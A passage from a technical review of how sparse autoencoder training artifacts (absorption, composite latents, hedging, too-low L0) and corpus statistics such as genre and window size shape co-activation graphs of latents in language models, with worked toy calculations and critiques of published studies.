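In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used four features with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature had strength 1 when active. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features exactly when they fired independently.

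The researchers then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping feature 1's rate at 5%. This makes feature 0 a parent and feature 1 its child, just as "starts with S" is a parent of "short" because it fires on that word and many others. The autoencoder still learned perfect latents for the two unrelated features, but not for the parent and child. Latent 0 kept the parent's direction in its decoder but did not fire when the child was present. Latent 1's decoder direction became the sum of the parent and child directions.

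This is absorption, and it can reverse the sign of the correlation between two latents. The parent and child features have a phi coefficient of about 0.40. If absorption is complete, their latents never fire together, and phi is about −0.11. A graph of this dictionary would show the two latents as negatively correlated, although the child feature never occurs without the parent.

The paper's proof shows why training moves in this direction. Let $f_p$ and $f_c$ be the directions of parent and child, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The two latents have activations

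$$z_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_p-\delta f_c)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_c\cdot x)$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = z_p\,f_p + z_c\,(f_c+\delta f_p)$$

If only the parent is present, then $z_p = 1$ and $z_c = 0$, which is correct. If both are present, then $z_p = 1-\delta$ and $z_c = 1$. The parent latent supplies $1-\delta$ of the parent direction, the child latent supplies the remaining $\delta$, and the reconstruction is again perfect. So the reconstruction loss is zero for every $\delta$, and only the sparsity penalty can decide between them. The average L1 cost is

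$$p_{both}\,(2-\delta) + p_{alone}$$

where $p_{both}$ is the share of inputs with parent and child and $p_{alone}$ the share with the parent only. In the toy model this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent, which slightly overstates the benefit of absorption. Many autoencoders fix decoder directions at length 1, so the activation has to grow instead, and the sparsity penalty for an input with both features falls from 2 to about 1.41, not to 1. The penalty still falls at every step of absorption.

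With more realistic data, absorption is often incomplete. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary around 1, a single child latent could no longer reproduce the proportions of the two features on every input, so the parent latent made up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent switched off. The number of joint firings recorded therefore depends heavily on the threshold for counting a latent as active. Counting every activation above zero would record most of these inputs as joint firings, while a cut-off of 0.5 would discard most of them.

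The implication does not have to be strict either. In another version, 5% of the child's firings happened without the parent, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. That pair would still look strongly associated in a co-activation graph.

The paper also found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. The experiment used twelve features and an average of two active latents. However, the stated firing probabilities add up to an average of 2.14 active features, so the autoencoder had slightly too few active latents. This makes the evidence less clear, because having too few active latents distorts them for a separate reason, discussed below.

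Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, because the parent latent must detect "parent without child" while still writing the plain parent direction. A tied autoencoder uses the same direction for both, so it cannot do this, and on the four-feature data it recovers every feature.

A short calculation shows why tying works here and suggests where it would stop working. With two latents of unit length, the tied alternative to the true features is the rotated pair $(f_p-f_c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_p+f_c)/\sqrt{2}$. This represents parent and child together with one latent, but it needs both latents for the parent alone. Either way the L1 cost is $\sqrt{2}$. The true features cost 1 for the parent alone and 2 for both, so if $q$ is the share of the parent's occurrences that include the child, the average cost per occurrence is $1+q$. The true features are cheaper as long as

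$$1+q < \sqrt{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad q < 0.41$$

In the toy model, $q$ is 0.2. If a child accompanied its parent more than about 41% of the time, the rotated pair would have a lower loss, even in a tied autoencoder with enough latents for every feature.

### Composite latents

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but training can also merge unrelated features when a dictionary has spare latents.

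Suppose there are four independent features, each firing on 20% of inputs, and an untied autoencoder with eight latents. Ideally, four latents would match the features and the other four would die. Training can instead use a spare latent for the combination of features 0 and 1, which occur together on 4% of inputs by chance. When both are present, this composite latent fires and the two single latents stay silent. A tied autoencoder trained on the same data learns the four features, and its spare latents die.

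The composite has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents. Two separate latents, each with an activation of 1, have a total penalty of 2. The sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$, so one latent of unit length pointing along the sum needs an activation of only 1.41. Both options reconstruct the input perfectly, but the composite lowers the penalty by 0.59 each time the pair occurs. Because the latent was otherwise idle, using it this way doesn't displace anything else.

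Here too, the co-activation statistics misrepresent how the features are related. The features are independent, so their phi is zero, but each single-feature latent now fires on 16% of inputs and never with the other, which gives the two latents a phi of about −0.19. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the two concepts exclude each other.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes the same effect with colors and shapes. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could learn six latents, one for each color and each shape, and two of them would fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and only one would fire. The sparsity penalty favors the nine combination latents, although the model has only six features.

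But the number of combinations soon becomes a problem. With ten colors and ten shapes, a dictionary needs only 20 latents to represent the parts separately, but 100 to represent every combination. A spare latent lowers the training loss most when it represents a common combination, so we should expect common combinations to get composite latents first and rarer ones to remain as pairs of latents that fire together. If so, the observed co-firing comes disproportionately from combinations too rare to have their own latent.

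The "true" features in such experiments are not always clear. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), Anders and colleagues built inputs that each contained one feature from the pair $x_1$, $x_2$ and one from the pair $y_1$, $y_2$. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, storing $x_1$ and $x_2$ as opposite directions on one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as opposite directions on the other. Autoencoders trained on this two-dimensional space mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as $x_1$ with $y_1$.

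Commenters objected that this might not be a failure. In the first dataset the two active features always had the same strength, so every data point lay on a diagonal and nothing in the data indicated the axes the researchers had in mind. The post's lead author accepted the criticism of that dataset, but the result also held when the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The L1 penalty explains this result too, since it averages 1 with latents along the axes and about 0.94 with latents along the diagonals, though this margin is much smaller than in the first dataset.

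The researchers then made three quarters of the inputs contain only one feature. Latents along the axes should now give a clearly lower loss, about 0.63 against 0.77 if the small network stores the features in the same way. Training found the true features more often than before, but still not reliably, so at least some of these composites come from optimization getting stuck, not from the objective itself.

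This example also shows that merging can create co-firing. To reconstruct an input with $x_1$ at 0.9 and $y_1$ at 0.3 exactly from the diagonals, the latent for "$x_1$ with $y_1$" must fire at about 0.85 and the latent for "$x_1$ with $y_2$" at about 0.42, although $y_2$ is absent. Both must fire because neither merged latent alone matches the input's proportions.

### Too few latents

Hedging, by contrast, does not require a sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues studied the smallest possible case, with two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with one latent. Ideally, the latent represents only one of the features.

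Suppose feature 2 fires only when feature 1 does. Let the latent point along $(1-\alpha)f_1+\alpha f_2$, scaled to length 1, so that $\alpha=0$ is the ideal latent. If feature 1 fires alone with probability $P_1$ and both fire with probability $P_{12}$, and the encoder and decoder are tied, the expected reconstruction loss is

$$L(\alpha)=\frac{P_1\,\alpha^2+P_{12}\,(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$$

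With $P_1=0.3$ and $P_{12}=0.1$, the ideal latent has a loss of 0.10, because it misses feature 2 completely whenever that feature appears. Mixing in some of feature 2 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong when feature 1 is alone and better when both are present. The loss is lowest, at about 0.07, near $\alpha=0.23$. With the probabilities swapped, the minimum is near $\alpha=0.46$, so the latent is close to an even mixture. According to the paper, adding an L1 penalty barely moves the minimum.

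In this setting the slope of the curve at $\alpha=0$ is $-2P_{12}$, so the pure latent is never the best one if the child ever appears. Squared error adds to the problem because it penalizes one large error more than several small ones. A latent that is slightly wrong about both features therefore does better than one that captures the first perfectly but misses the second.

The other experiments included the decoder bias $b_{dec}$, which changes what counts as a useful mixture. Suppose the latent fires at a fixed strength exactly when feature 1 is present. The bias can supply feature 2 at the rate it occurs without feature 1, and the latent then only has to supply the difference:

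$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

This simple calculation predicts the sign of the mixing in all four of the paper's cases.

| Relation between the features | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Difference | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only feature 1; the bias took up feature 2 |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
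| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A positive part of feature 2, if the L1 penalty was weak |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative part of feature 2 |

When two features are anti-correlated, the latent for feature 1 subtracts feature 2 even when feature 2 is absent. Feature 2 is less likely than usual when feature 1 is present, so the bias adds too much of it, and the latent subtracts some to compensate. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. It can prevent positive mixing between features that are only loosely correlated, because a positive component of feature 2 in the encoder makes the latent fire on extra inputs, which increases the penalty. A negative component causes no extra firing, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

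With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features exactly in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases. Ordinary correlation therefore causes no distortion when there are as many latents as features, and the latents fire together as often as the features do, with a phi of about 0.13 in the positively correlated case. In the strict hierarchy, however, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

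Tying the weights doesn't protect against hedging, because hedging affects the encoder and decoder in the same way. When a tied autoencoder with five latents is trained on twenty independent features, it learns the five that contribute most to the loss. If a feature without its own latent instead fires whenever either of two represented features does, both of their latents take on part of it. Each latent also takes on a negative part of the other's feature, which prevents the two from adding the missing feature twice when both fire.

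When the missing feature appears alone, both latents fire weakly. Training created this co-firing pair, and the labels a researcher would naturally give the two latents would not mention the feature that makes them fire together. A penalty for overlapping decoder directions wouldn't help, because the mixed latents' directions can still be perpendicular.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature but be unable to activate them all at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average and the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are otherwise unrelated.

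A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then started another autoencoder from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive part of feature 0, but no part of one another's features. When the researchers reversed the correlation, the same latents picked up a negative part of feature 0, and with no correlation there was no mixing. Starting from the correct solution rules out the explanation that training failed to find it, and shows that the objective pushes the autoencoder away from it.

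The shortfall was only 10%, and larger ones did more damage. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

The pattern held in a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With the autoencoder's L0 at 5, every latent mixed features. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore look much worse on a plot of reconstruction error against sparsity, which researchers often use to compare autoencoders. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

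The effects of setting the L0 too low are also harder to undo than those of setting it too high. The autoencoder ended with the right features when its L0 was lowered gradually from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it was raised from 2 to 11.

Dictionary width and L0 also interact. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the researchers expected the best L0 to be 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The latents were cleanest near that value, but because of hedging they still contained parts of the features that had no latent, so setting L0 correctly doesn't make up for a narrow dictionary.

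If an SAE allows too few latents to fire on each input, this limits co-activation, and training builds the correlations between features into the decoder directions instead. Agreement between co-activation and decoder geometry is then weaker evidence that the model places two concepts close together, because training may have given their latents similar directions by mixing the same correlated feature into both.

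### What it takes to recover the true features

The paper proves a general version of this result for a tied TopK autoencoder without biases, with one latent per feature. Let $T_K$ be the set of latents that fire when the dictionary is correct, and $m_j$ the strength of feature $j$. If for some pair of features

$$P(i \in T_K,\; m_j > 0,\; j \notin T_K) > 0$$

then the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction loss. In plain words, feature $j$ is sometimes present but left out because other latents have used up the budget. Mixing a little of feature $j$ into latent $i$ then lowers the loss. The correct dictionary is safe from this only if no input ever contains more than $K$ active features.

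That condition is hard to meet. If five independent features each fire on 40% of inputs, an average of two fire per input, but three or more fire on about 32% of inputs, and a TopK autoencoder with $K=2$ would violate the condition on all of those. BatchTopK avoids much of the problem by letting some inputs use more latents than others, which is presumably why it could recover all five features with an average of exactly 2.

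The theorem doesn't explain the signs seen in the experiments, though. The slope it derives depends on the product of two feature strengths, which is always positive, so it predicts positive mixing even for uncorrelated or anti-correlated features. The paper's remark that the correlation sets the sign doesn't follow from the proof. The experiments probably differ because the trained autoencoders had biases. As in the single-latent case, a bias can account for the average amount of a missing feature, leaving the latents to represent deviations from it.

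Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, approach recovery from the other side and prove that a particular training method succeeds. Their method adjusts each latent's bias during training so that it fires sparsely without dying. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths:

$$x_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{\ell,i}\,v_i, \qquad h_{\ell,i}\ge 0, \qquad \lVert h_\ell\rVert_0 \le s$$

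Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $h_{\ell,i}$ is its strength on input $\ell$. The last condition allows at most $s$ of the $n$ features to be active on any one input, which directly limits co-occurrence. The method provably recovers every feature when the data come from this model and meet some further conditions.

A limit on the number of features per input can't be enough by itself to identify the features. Suppose two features always occur together, so that $P(j\mid i)=P(i\mid j)=1$, and always in the same proportion. The data are then identical to data with a single feature pointing along their sum, so no algorithm could distinguish the two cases. Each feature must sometimes appear without the other, or at least in different proportions. Guarantees of this kind support the method, but they apply to language models only as far as their assumptions do, and many concepts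 in natural text rarely appear apart.

### Correlations inside the model

So far the researchers have fixed the feature directions, usually at right angles, and changed only how often features fire together. A real model learns its own directions, and recent theory suggests that correlations between features affect which directions it learns.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. Each network squeezes the list into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. The network plays the part of the language model here, not of the sparse autoencoder, and the words are its known features. If $w_i$ is the direction of word $i$ and $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present, the reconstruction is

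$$\hat{f}_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

The sum is interference, the amount that other words add to the reading for word $i$ because their directions overlap with its own. The usual theory of superposition treats interference as noise, which the network keeps small by spreading directions apart and removes with the ReLU and a negative bias. But if "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, so interference between them helps, and the network does better by placing their directions close together.

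The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present. In 81% of real passages containing the word, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. The months formed a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" lay near December, and when all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

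Correlations shape feature directions more when the network has fewer dimensions. In an artificial example with twelve features correlated in a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it stored them mostly as pairs of opposites, and with twelve it made all their directions perpendicular. Clusters of related words were distinct in a network with 200 dimensions and fainter with 800, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper attributes this to the size of the weights, since giving $d$ features nearly independent directions requires a total squared weight of about $d$, while projecting them onto $m$ shared dimensions requires only $m$. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so this could plausibly explain why related features cluster in them too.

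Another 2026 paper, *Spectral Superposition*, distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts overlap because they are related. In its example, the features of a hand game interfere with one another, and so do the features of a coin, but the two sets don't interfere with each other. Extracting one direction for each of the five features would miss this grouping.

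These results make the text explanation and the encoding explanation harder to separate. Words that occur together in text can end up with related directions in the model, so a group of latents may reflect both the text and the model's encoding. Even if a co-firing group also forms a neat shape in activation space, it may still ultimately come from the text.

Some shapes have a different origin. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of pairs of US cities, and it learned a map even though no cities were correlated in the data. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. The network learned this map because the task required coordinates. They suggest checking whether a shape in activation space matches the co-activation pattern of its features. If it doesn't, the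 model probably uses the shape for a computation.

### What carries over to real dictionaries

The toy models suggest that the sparsity penalty alone is unlikely to explain why two latents often fire together. When the penalty distorts a dictionary, it usually merges features that should have separate latents. Absorption and composite latents both replace a joint firing with a single one, so latents that still often fire together do so despite the penalty. Strong avoidance between latents is more suspect as a training artifact, because training can produce it from features that are independent or even positively associated.

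Training can still create positive associations when there are too few latents and several of them share a missing feature, or when merged latents have to correct each other's proportions. Both conditions are realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B is around 200, while most published dictionaries they surveyed have an L0 below 100. *A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, so it isn't confined to toy data.

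The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. Most of the experiments give active features a fixed strength and perpendicular directions. When feature strength was allowed to vary, full absorption became partial. When directions were allowed to overlap, the L0 results became noisier but kept the same pattern. Overlap should also weaken the incentive to merge related features. If two unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, their sum has length 1.61, so a composite latent reduces total activation by 0.39, compared with 0.59 for perpendicular directions. Features that the model has placed close together because they co-occur may therefore be somewhat less prone to merging than the toy models suggest.

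A more basic limitation is that nearly all these experiments assume one direction per feature. They can show what training does to distinct concepts that occur together, but not how it divides a multi-dimensional feature among several latents. A co-firing group in a real dictionary could therefore be a product of training even if its latents are neither hedged nor absorbed.

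## Statistics over large text corpora: communities of latents

Outside toy models, researchers can count co-activation across all the latents in a dictionary and see which groups emerge. On ordinary text, the most visible groups are very large and tend to correspond to types of document.

### The lobes study

Li and colleagues asked whether latents that fire together also have similar decoder directions, much as neurons with related functions often sit close together in the brain. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, with an average L0 of 41, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The text came from The Pile, a public collection that labels each document with its source, such as Wikipedia or StackExchange. They counted joint firings within 256-token blocks, using at most 51 million tokens from 50,000 documents.

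The researchers computed phi coefficients from these counts and used spectral clustering to divide the dictionary into groups of latents, called lobes. The clustering used only the firing records, so any match between the lobes and the decoder directions had to reflect a property of the latents.

With two lobes, the dictionary split roughly in half, with one half firing mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the code-and-mathematics lobe stayed largely intact, and the prose lobe divided into one part more active on short messages and dialogue, including chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and another more active on scientific papers. The code-and-mathematics lobe also appeared with each of the four other association measures tested, so it doesn't depend on using phi.

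To name the lobes, they ran 10,000 documents through the model, noted which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block of text, and tallied the results by source. This is a sensible way to describe a lobe, but it isn't independent evidence that the lobe is real, because latents grouped for firing in the same documents will almost inevitably favour some type of document.

The researchers ran two tests comparing the lobes with the decoder directions. In the first, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their directions. They then measured how well the two clusterings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the geometric clustering.

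For the second test, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and checked it on the other 20%. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of the same regression trained on random directions. Phi gave the best match with geometry in both tests.

The match extends beyond the coarse lobes. Pairs of latents with similar directions had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, although the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12.

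### How much the match with geometry proves

A distance of 954 standard deviations makes it practically certain that the agreement isn't due to chance, but the agreement could still be weak. Suppose both clusterings divide 16,384 latents into equal halves. With shuffled labels, the adjusted mutual information would then have a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so a score of 0.06 would be about 954 standard deviations from zero. Two clusterings with that score agree on about 64% of latents, compared with 50% by chance. The real clusterings may match more closely than in this example.

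Random directions are also a weak null. A latent's activation depends on how well the model's activation vector aligns with the latent's encoder direction, so latents with similar encoder directions tend to fire on the same tokens. Encoder and decoder directions are usually similar, so almost any trained dictionary should show some link between geometry and co-activation.

Training with too low an L0 may strengthen the link, because it mixes correlated features into each other's latents. The dictionary in the lobes study has an L0 of 41, about a fifth of what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated to be the right L0 for a middle layer of this model. Repeating the comparison on a dictionary with an L0 near 200 would show how much of the match depends on the low L0.

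The match seems to fail at a finer scale. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity did not group their nine latents for colours, days and temperature. They point out that latents can jointly span a subspace while being nearly perpendicular, and that latents covering separate parts of a curved shape may also point in different directions. The two results are compatible because latents for code can share a broad direction that separates them from latents for prose, even if the latents for a single concept point in quite different directions.

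Even a close match would not show that the model computes in modules. The comparison with brain areas suggests that removing the code lobe would damage the model's coding but largely spare its prose. Co-activation counts and decoder directions can't test that. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

### Genre as a confound

Differences in document type alone can produce a lobe. Suppose 20% of blocks are code and the rest are prose, and two latents each fire in 30% of code blocks and 1% of prose blocks. One might respond to semicolons and the other to error messages. They fire independently within code and within prose, but over the whole corpus they fire together about four times as often as independence predicts, and their phi coefficient is 0.21. Any two latents with the same preference for code would get a similar edge, and a clustering algorithm would put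 them all in one group.

The 256-token window makes the problem much worse. Suppose the two latents fire at a hundredth of these rates when we count single tokens. They still fire together about four times as often as expected, but phi drops to 0.002. A graph based on phi over wide windows therefore gives a lot of weight to shared genre, while one based on single tokens would give it little weight.

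We can't learn much from the number of lobes either, because the researchers chose it. The code-and-mathematics lobe remained when they went from two groups to three, which is mildly reassuring. But the largest division in the dictionary probably reflects the largest division in The Pile, and would presumably have been somewhere else in a corpus without code.

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reach a related conclusion from the training objective. A topic model represents each document as a mixture of topics, and in the classical version each topic is a probability distribution over words. In their version, a document's embedding $D$ (a single vector for the whole document) is the sum of many small contributions, each pointing in the direction of one topic, plus some noise. If the topics' strengths are independent and the contributions become numerous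 and small, the most probable strengths $a$ are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert a\rVert_1, \qquad a \ge 0$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\beta$ sets the penalty on total strength. This is the loss of a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty, so they argue that latents are better understood as themes than as separate mechanisms that a researcher could steer.

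The derivation is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the same loss follows from any model that adds up directions with exponentially distributed strengths and Gaussian noise, whether the directions stand for topics, word endings or anything else. The derivation also assumes in one step that a parameter is large, but later sets it to 1. The theory describes one vector per document, while the dictionaries in co-activation studies encode each token separately.

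Counting in blocks removes much of this last difference, though. When researchers record only which latents fired in a 256-token block, they reduce the passage to an unordered set of latents, much as a topic model reduces a document to an unordered collection of words. The communities in a block-level graph are therefore likely to look like topics, whatever the individual latents are.

### Checking a graph against a textbook

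The chapters of a textbook are a finer standard than The Pile's source labels. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* used an introductory biology textbook and dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model.

Most of the work was choosing which latents to include. The researchers compared each latent's activity in the biology book with its activity in a world history and a geology textbook, and shortlisted up to 30,000. A language model then judged whether each latent's concept was visible in the example sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive of it. A latent counted as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeded its own threshold. It counted as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence in it. The researchers built a graph at each of the four levels, using Jaccard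 similarity and keeping each latent's strongest neighbours.

They scored each graph by assigning each latent to the chapter where it was most prominent, then measuring the share of total edge weight between latents from the same chapter. The last column gives the average distance between latents from the same chapter divided by the average distance between latents from different chapters, so lower is better.

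| Unit for counting | Edge weight within a chapter | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 |

Counting by chapter recovers the chapters worst because a book has few chapters, and many latents are present somewhere in most of them. Chapter-level counts therefore barely distinguish one pair of latents from another. Sentences provide far more observations, and each covers a narrow topic.

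The high scores are partly circular. The edges were built without chapter labels, but the filter favoured latents whose activity was concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. Edges between such latents will tend to stay within chapters regardless of what the model does internally. The four graphs were also compared only with each other. A graph of the book's own words would probably recover its chapters too, and without that comparison it is hard to tell what the latents add.

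The paper also shows how a misleading label can make an edge easy to misread. One edge joined a latent labelled "yellow" to a latent for national parks, because most of the sentences where both fired were about Yellowstone. To catch such cases, the researchers give a language model some sentences where both latents fire and some where only one does, and ask it to name the relation. Naming the relation makes the graph easier to read correctly, but the edge still reflects a place name in the text, not a link the model makes between a colour and parks.

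### Graphs of tokens and prompts

A co-occurrence graph can also describe a single latent, with tokens as the nodes. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) built such a graph for each of 2,048 latents from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The nodes were the 30 tokens that appeared most often near the latent's strong activations, and an edge joined two tokens that appeared together there at least three times. The text was a synthetic mixture of 78,749 tokens, including code, web addresses, emails and passages in several languages. They then grouped the latents into ten clusters by the shapes of their graphs, so two latents could share a cluster without ever firing together.

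The clusters were tested against a simple label for each latent, based on whether its top tokens consisted mostly of letters, digits or punctuation. Purity, the share of latents that carry the most common label in their cluster, was 0.760, compared with 0.754 for clustering by decoder direction and 0.854 for clustering by plain token counts.

The first two scores are barely better than no clustering. About three quarters of the latents had the label "symbolic", so a single cluster containing every latent would have scored about 0.754. Unlike clustering by decoder direction, the graph method found one cluster in which latents for alphabetic tokens were the most common, but they made up only 52% of it. Token counts also separated alphabetic latents better, with a purity of 0.749. The paper presents the graphs as a complement to token counts, but these results give little support even for that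 claim.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a graph whose nodes are prompts. An automated system groups prompts with similar activations, then looks for latents that are unusually active in one group. Communities in this graph are sets of prompts, so they do not directly show which latents fire together.

### Using latents to study the text

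If corpus statistics mostly describe the corpus, researchers can use them to study it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run documents written by people or models through Llama 3.3 70B and record which of 65,536 latents fire anywhere in each document. They then look for pairs of latents that are strongly associated but have dissimilar labels, since a link between "dog" and "pet" is expected. They measure association with pointwise mutual information, rescaled so that 1 means two latents always appear together.

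In one test, the researchers added ten generated texts to 990 texts from The Pile. The additions included Croatian text full of emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method recovered all of these combinations. A language model searching the same collection for correlations found them inconsistently, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. In a larger test, where 1% of the texts were additions, the language model found the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian text with emojis in only one.

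This experiment is also the clearest evidence that changing the text alone can create edges. The model and the dictionary stayed the same, and changing one document in a hundred was enough to join latents that had no particular connection before.

Natural text gave similar results. In a sample of 5,000 documents from The Pile, latents for questions and answers appeared with latents for software, and latents for biography appeared with latents for categories. The researchers read the documents and found that the first pairing came from StackExchange discussions and the second from Wikipedia articles, which list their categories. From the graph alone, a reader might have concluded that the model stores biography and categorisation together.

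Jiang and colleagues also checked their pairs against the text. They relabelled each latent in a pair separately, asked a language model which documents contained each concept, and recalculated the association. Pairs from the dictionary generally held up better than pairs proposed by a language model or by a conventional topic model. This confirms that the concepts appear together in the documents, which is what an analyst of the dataset needs, but it doesn't test how Llama represents them.

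When the text is a model's training data, the method can lead to a finding about that model. In 10,000 examples used to train Tulu 3, an open model, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts were associated with a latent for hope in the responses. The association arose because a formatting instruction required the model generating the data to include the sentence "I hope it is correct". The correlation suggested what to test, and Tulu 3's responses to new prompts then established that it had learned to write this sentence. It sometimes did so for coding questions as well, particularly ones with several parts and a named character.

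### What counting can separate

One way to learn something about the cause of an edge is to count co-activations over both single tokens and blocks of text. Bhalla and colleagues found latents in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to the last digit of a year and others that respond to its decade. On the year 1987, a latent for years ending in 7 and a latent for the 1980s can fire together because both describe the same number. Latents for the 1980s and the 1990s would mostly fire on different tokens, but often in the same history article. An edge that appears when counting over blocks but not over single tokens therefore reflects a shared passage, and need not mean that the model combines the two concepts.

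A wide window can also make mutually exclusive latents appear associated. If each day of the week has its own latent, the seven latents rarely fire on the same token, but all of them may fire in a block taken from a timetable. The block-level graph then shows a tight community, which suggests a topic, while a token-level graph would show latents that exclude each other, which suggests that they represent different options from one set.

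A researcher can also change the text, counting within code alone or within prose alone. If an edge comes from genre, it should weaken, as it does for the semicolon and error-message latents. If the model's encoding or the autoencoder's training makes latent B fire whenever latent A does, the share of A's firings on which B also fires should be similar in every kind of document. This share is more useful here than phi, which also depends on the latents' firing rates. A stable share doesn't completely rule out the text explanation, though, because some concepts appear together in nearly everything people write.

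More text won't show whether two latents fire together because of how the model encodes a concept or because of how the dictionary was trained. Two latents that fire on the same tokens in every genre might represent parts from which the model builds a concept, or each might have absorbed a share of a feature that the dictionary has no latent for. Both causes are fixed once the model and the dictionary are fixed, so both can produce the same counts on any corpus.

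## Close study of small clusters: composition, ambiguity and shared subspaces

To learn what a particular group of latents does, a researcher has to pick a small cluster and check which of its latents fire on which tokens, and how strongly, because counts over a whole dictionary don't show this. Clarke and colleagues did such a check for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in December 2024, in the main study of small co-firing clusters so far.

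When Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom sought funding for *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, they asked what share of latents should be interpreted in groups, and whether the subspace a group covers is ever a better unit of analysis than a single latent. Bloom compared sparse autoencoders to a microscope that researchers are still perfecting, and described the project as a study of one of its flaws.

### From a cluster to a picture

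The GPT-2 counts cover about two million tokens and seven layer 8 dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents. Many pairs of latents fired together far less often than independent firing would predict, and some more often. After the researchers removed weak edges, many latents had no edges left. The rest formed clusters, and the share of latents in a cluster fell as dictionaries got wider, then levelled off. We can't use this share to work out how many latents people need to read in groups, because it depends on a cut-off that differs between dictionaries.

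To examine a cluster, they collected text on which its latents fire and recorded only those latents' activations for each token. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. A token described by eight activations can then be plotted as a point in two or three dimensions.

The plot leaves out every latent outside the cluster. In GPT-2 about 30 latents are active on a typical token, so a cluster of five or eight can include only some of them. The omission matters more in Gemma, where the researchers found that the most active latents in the region a cluster maps out are less likely to belong to the cluster than in GPT-2.

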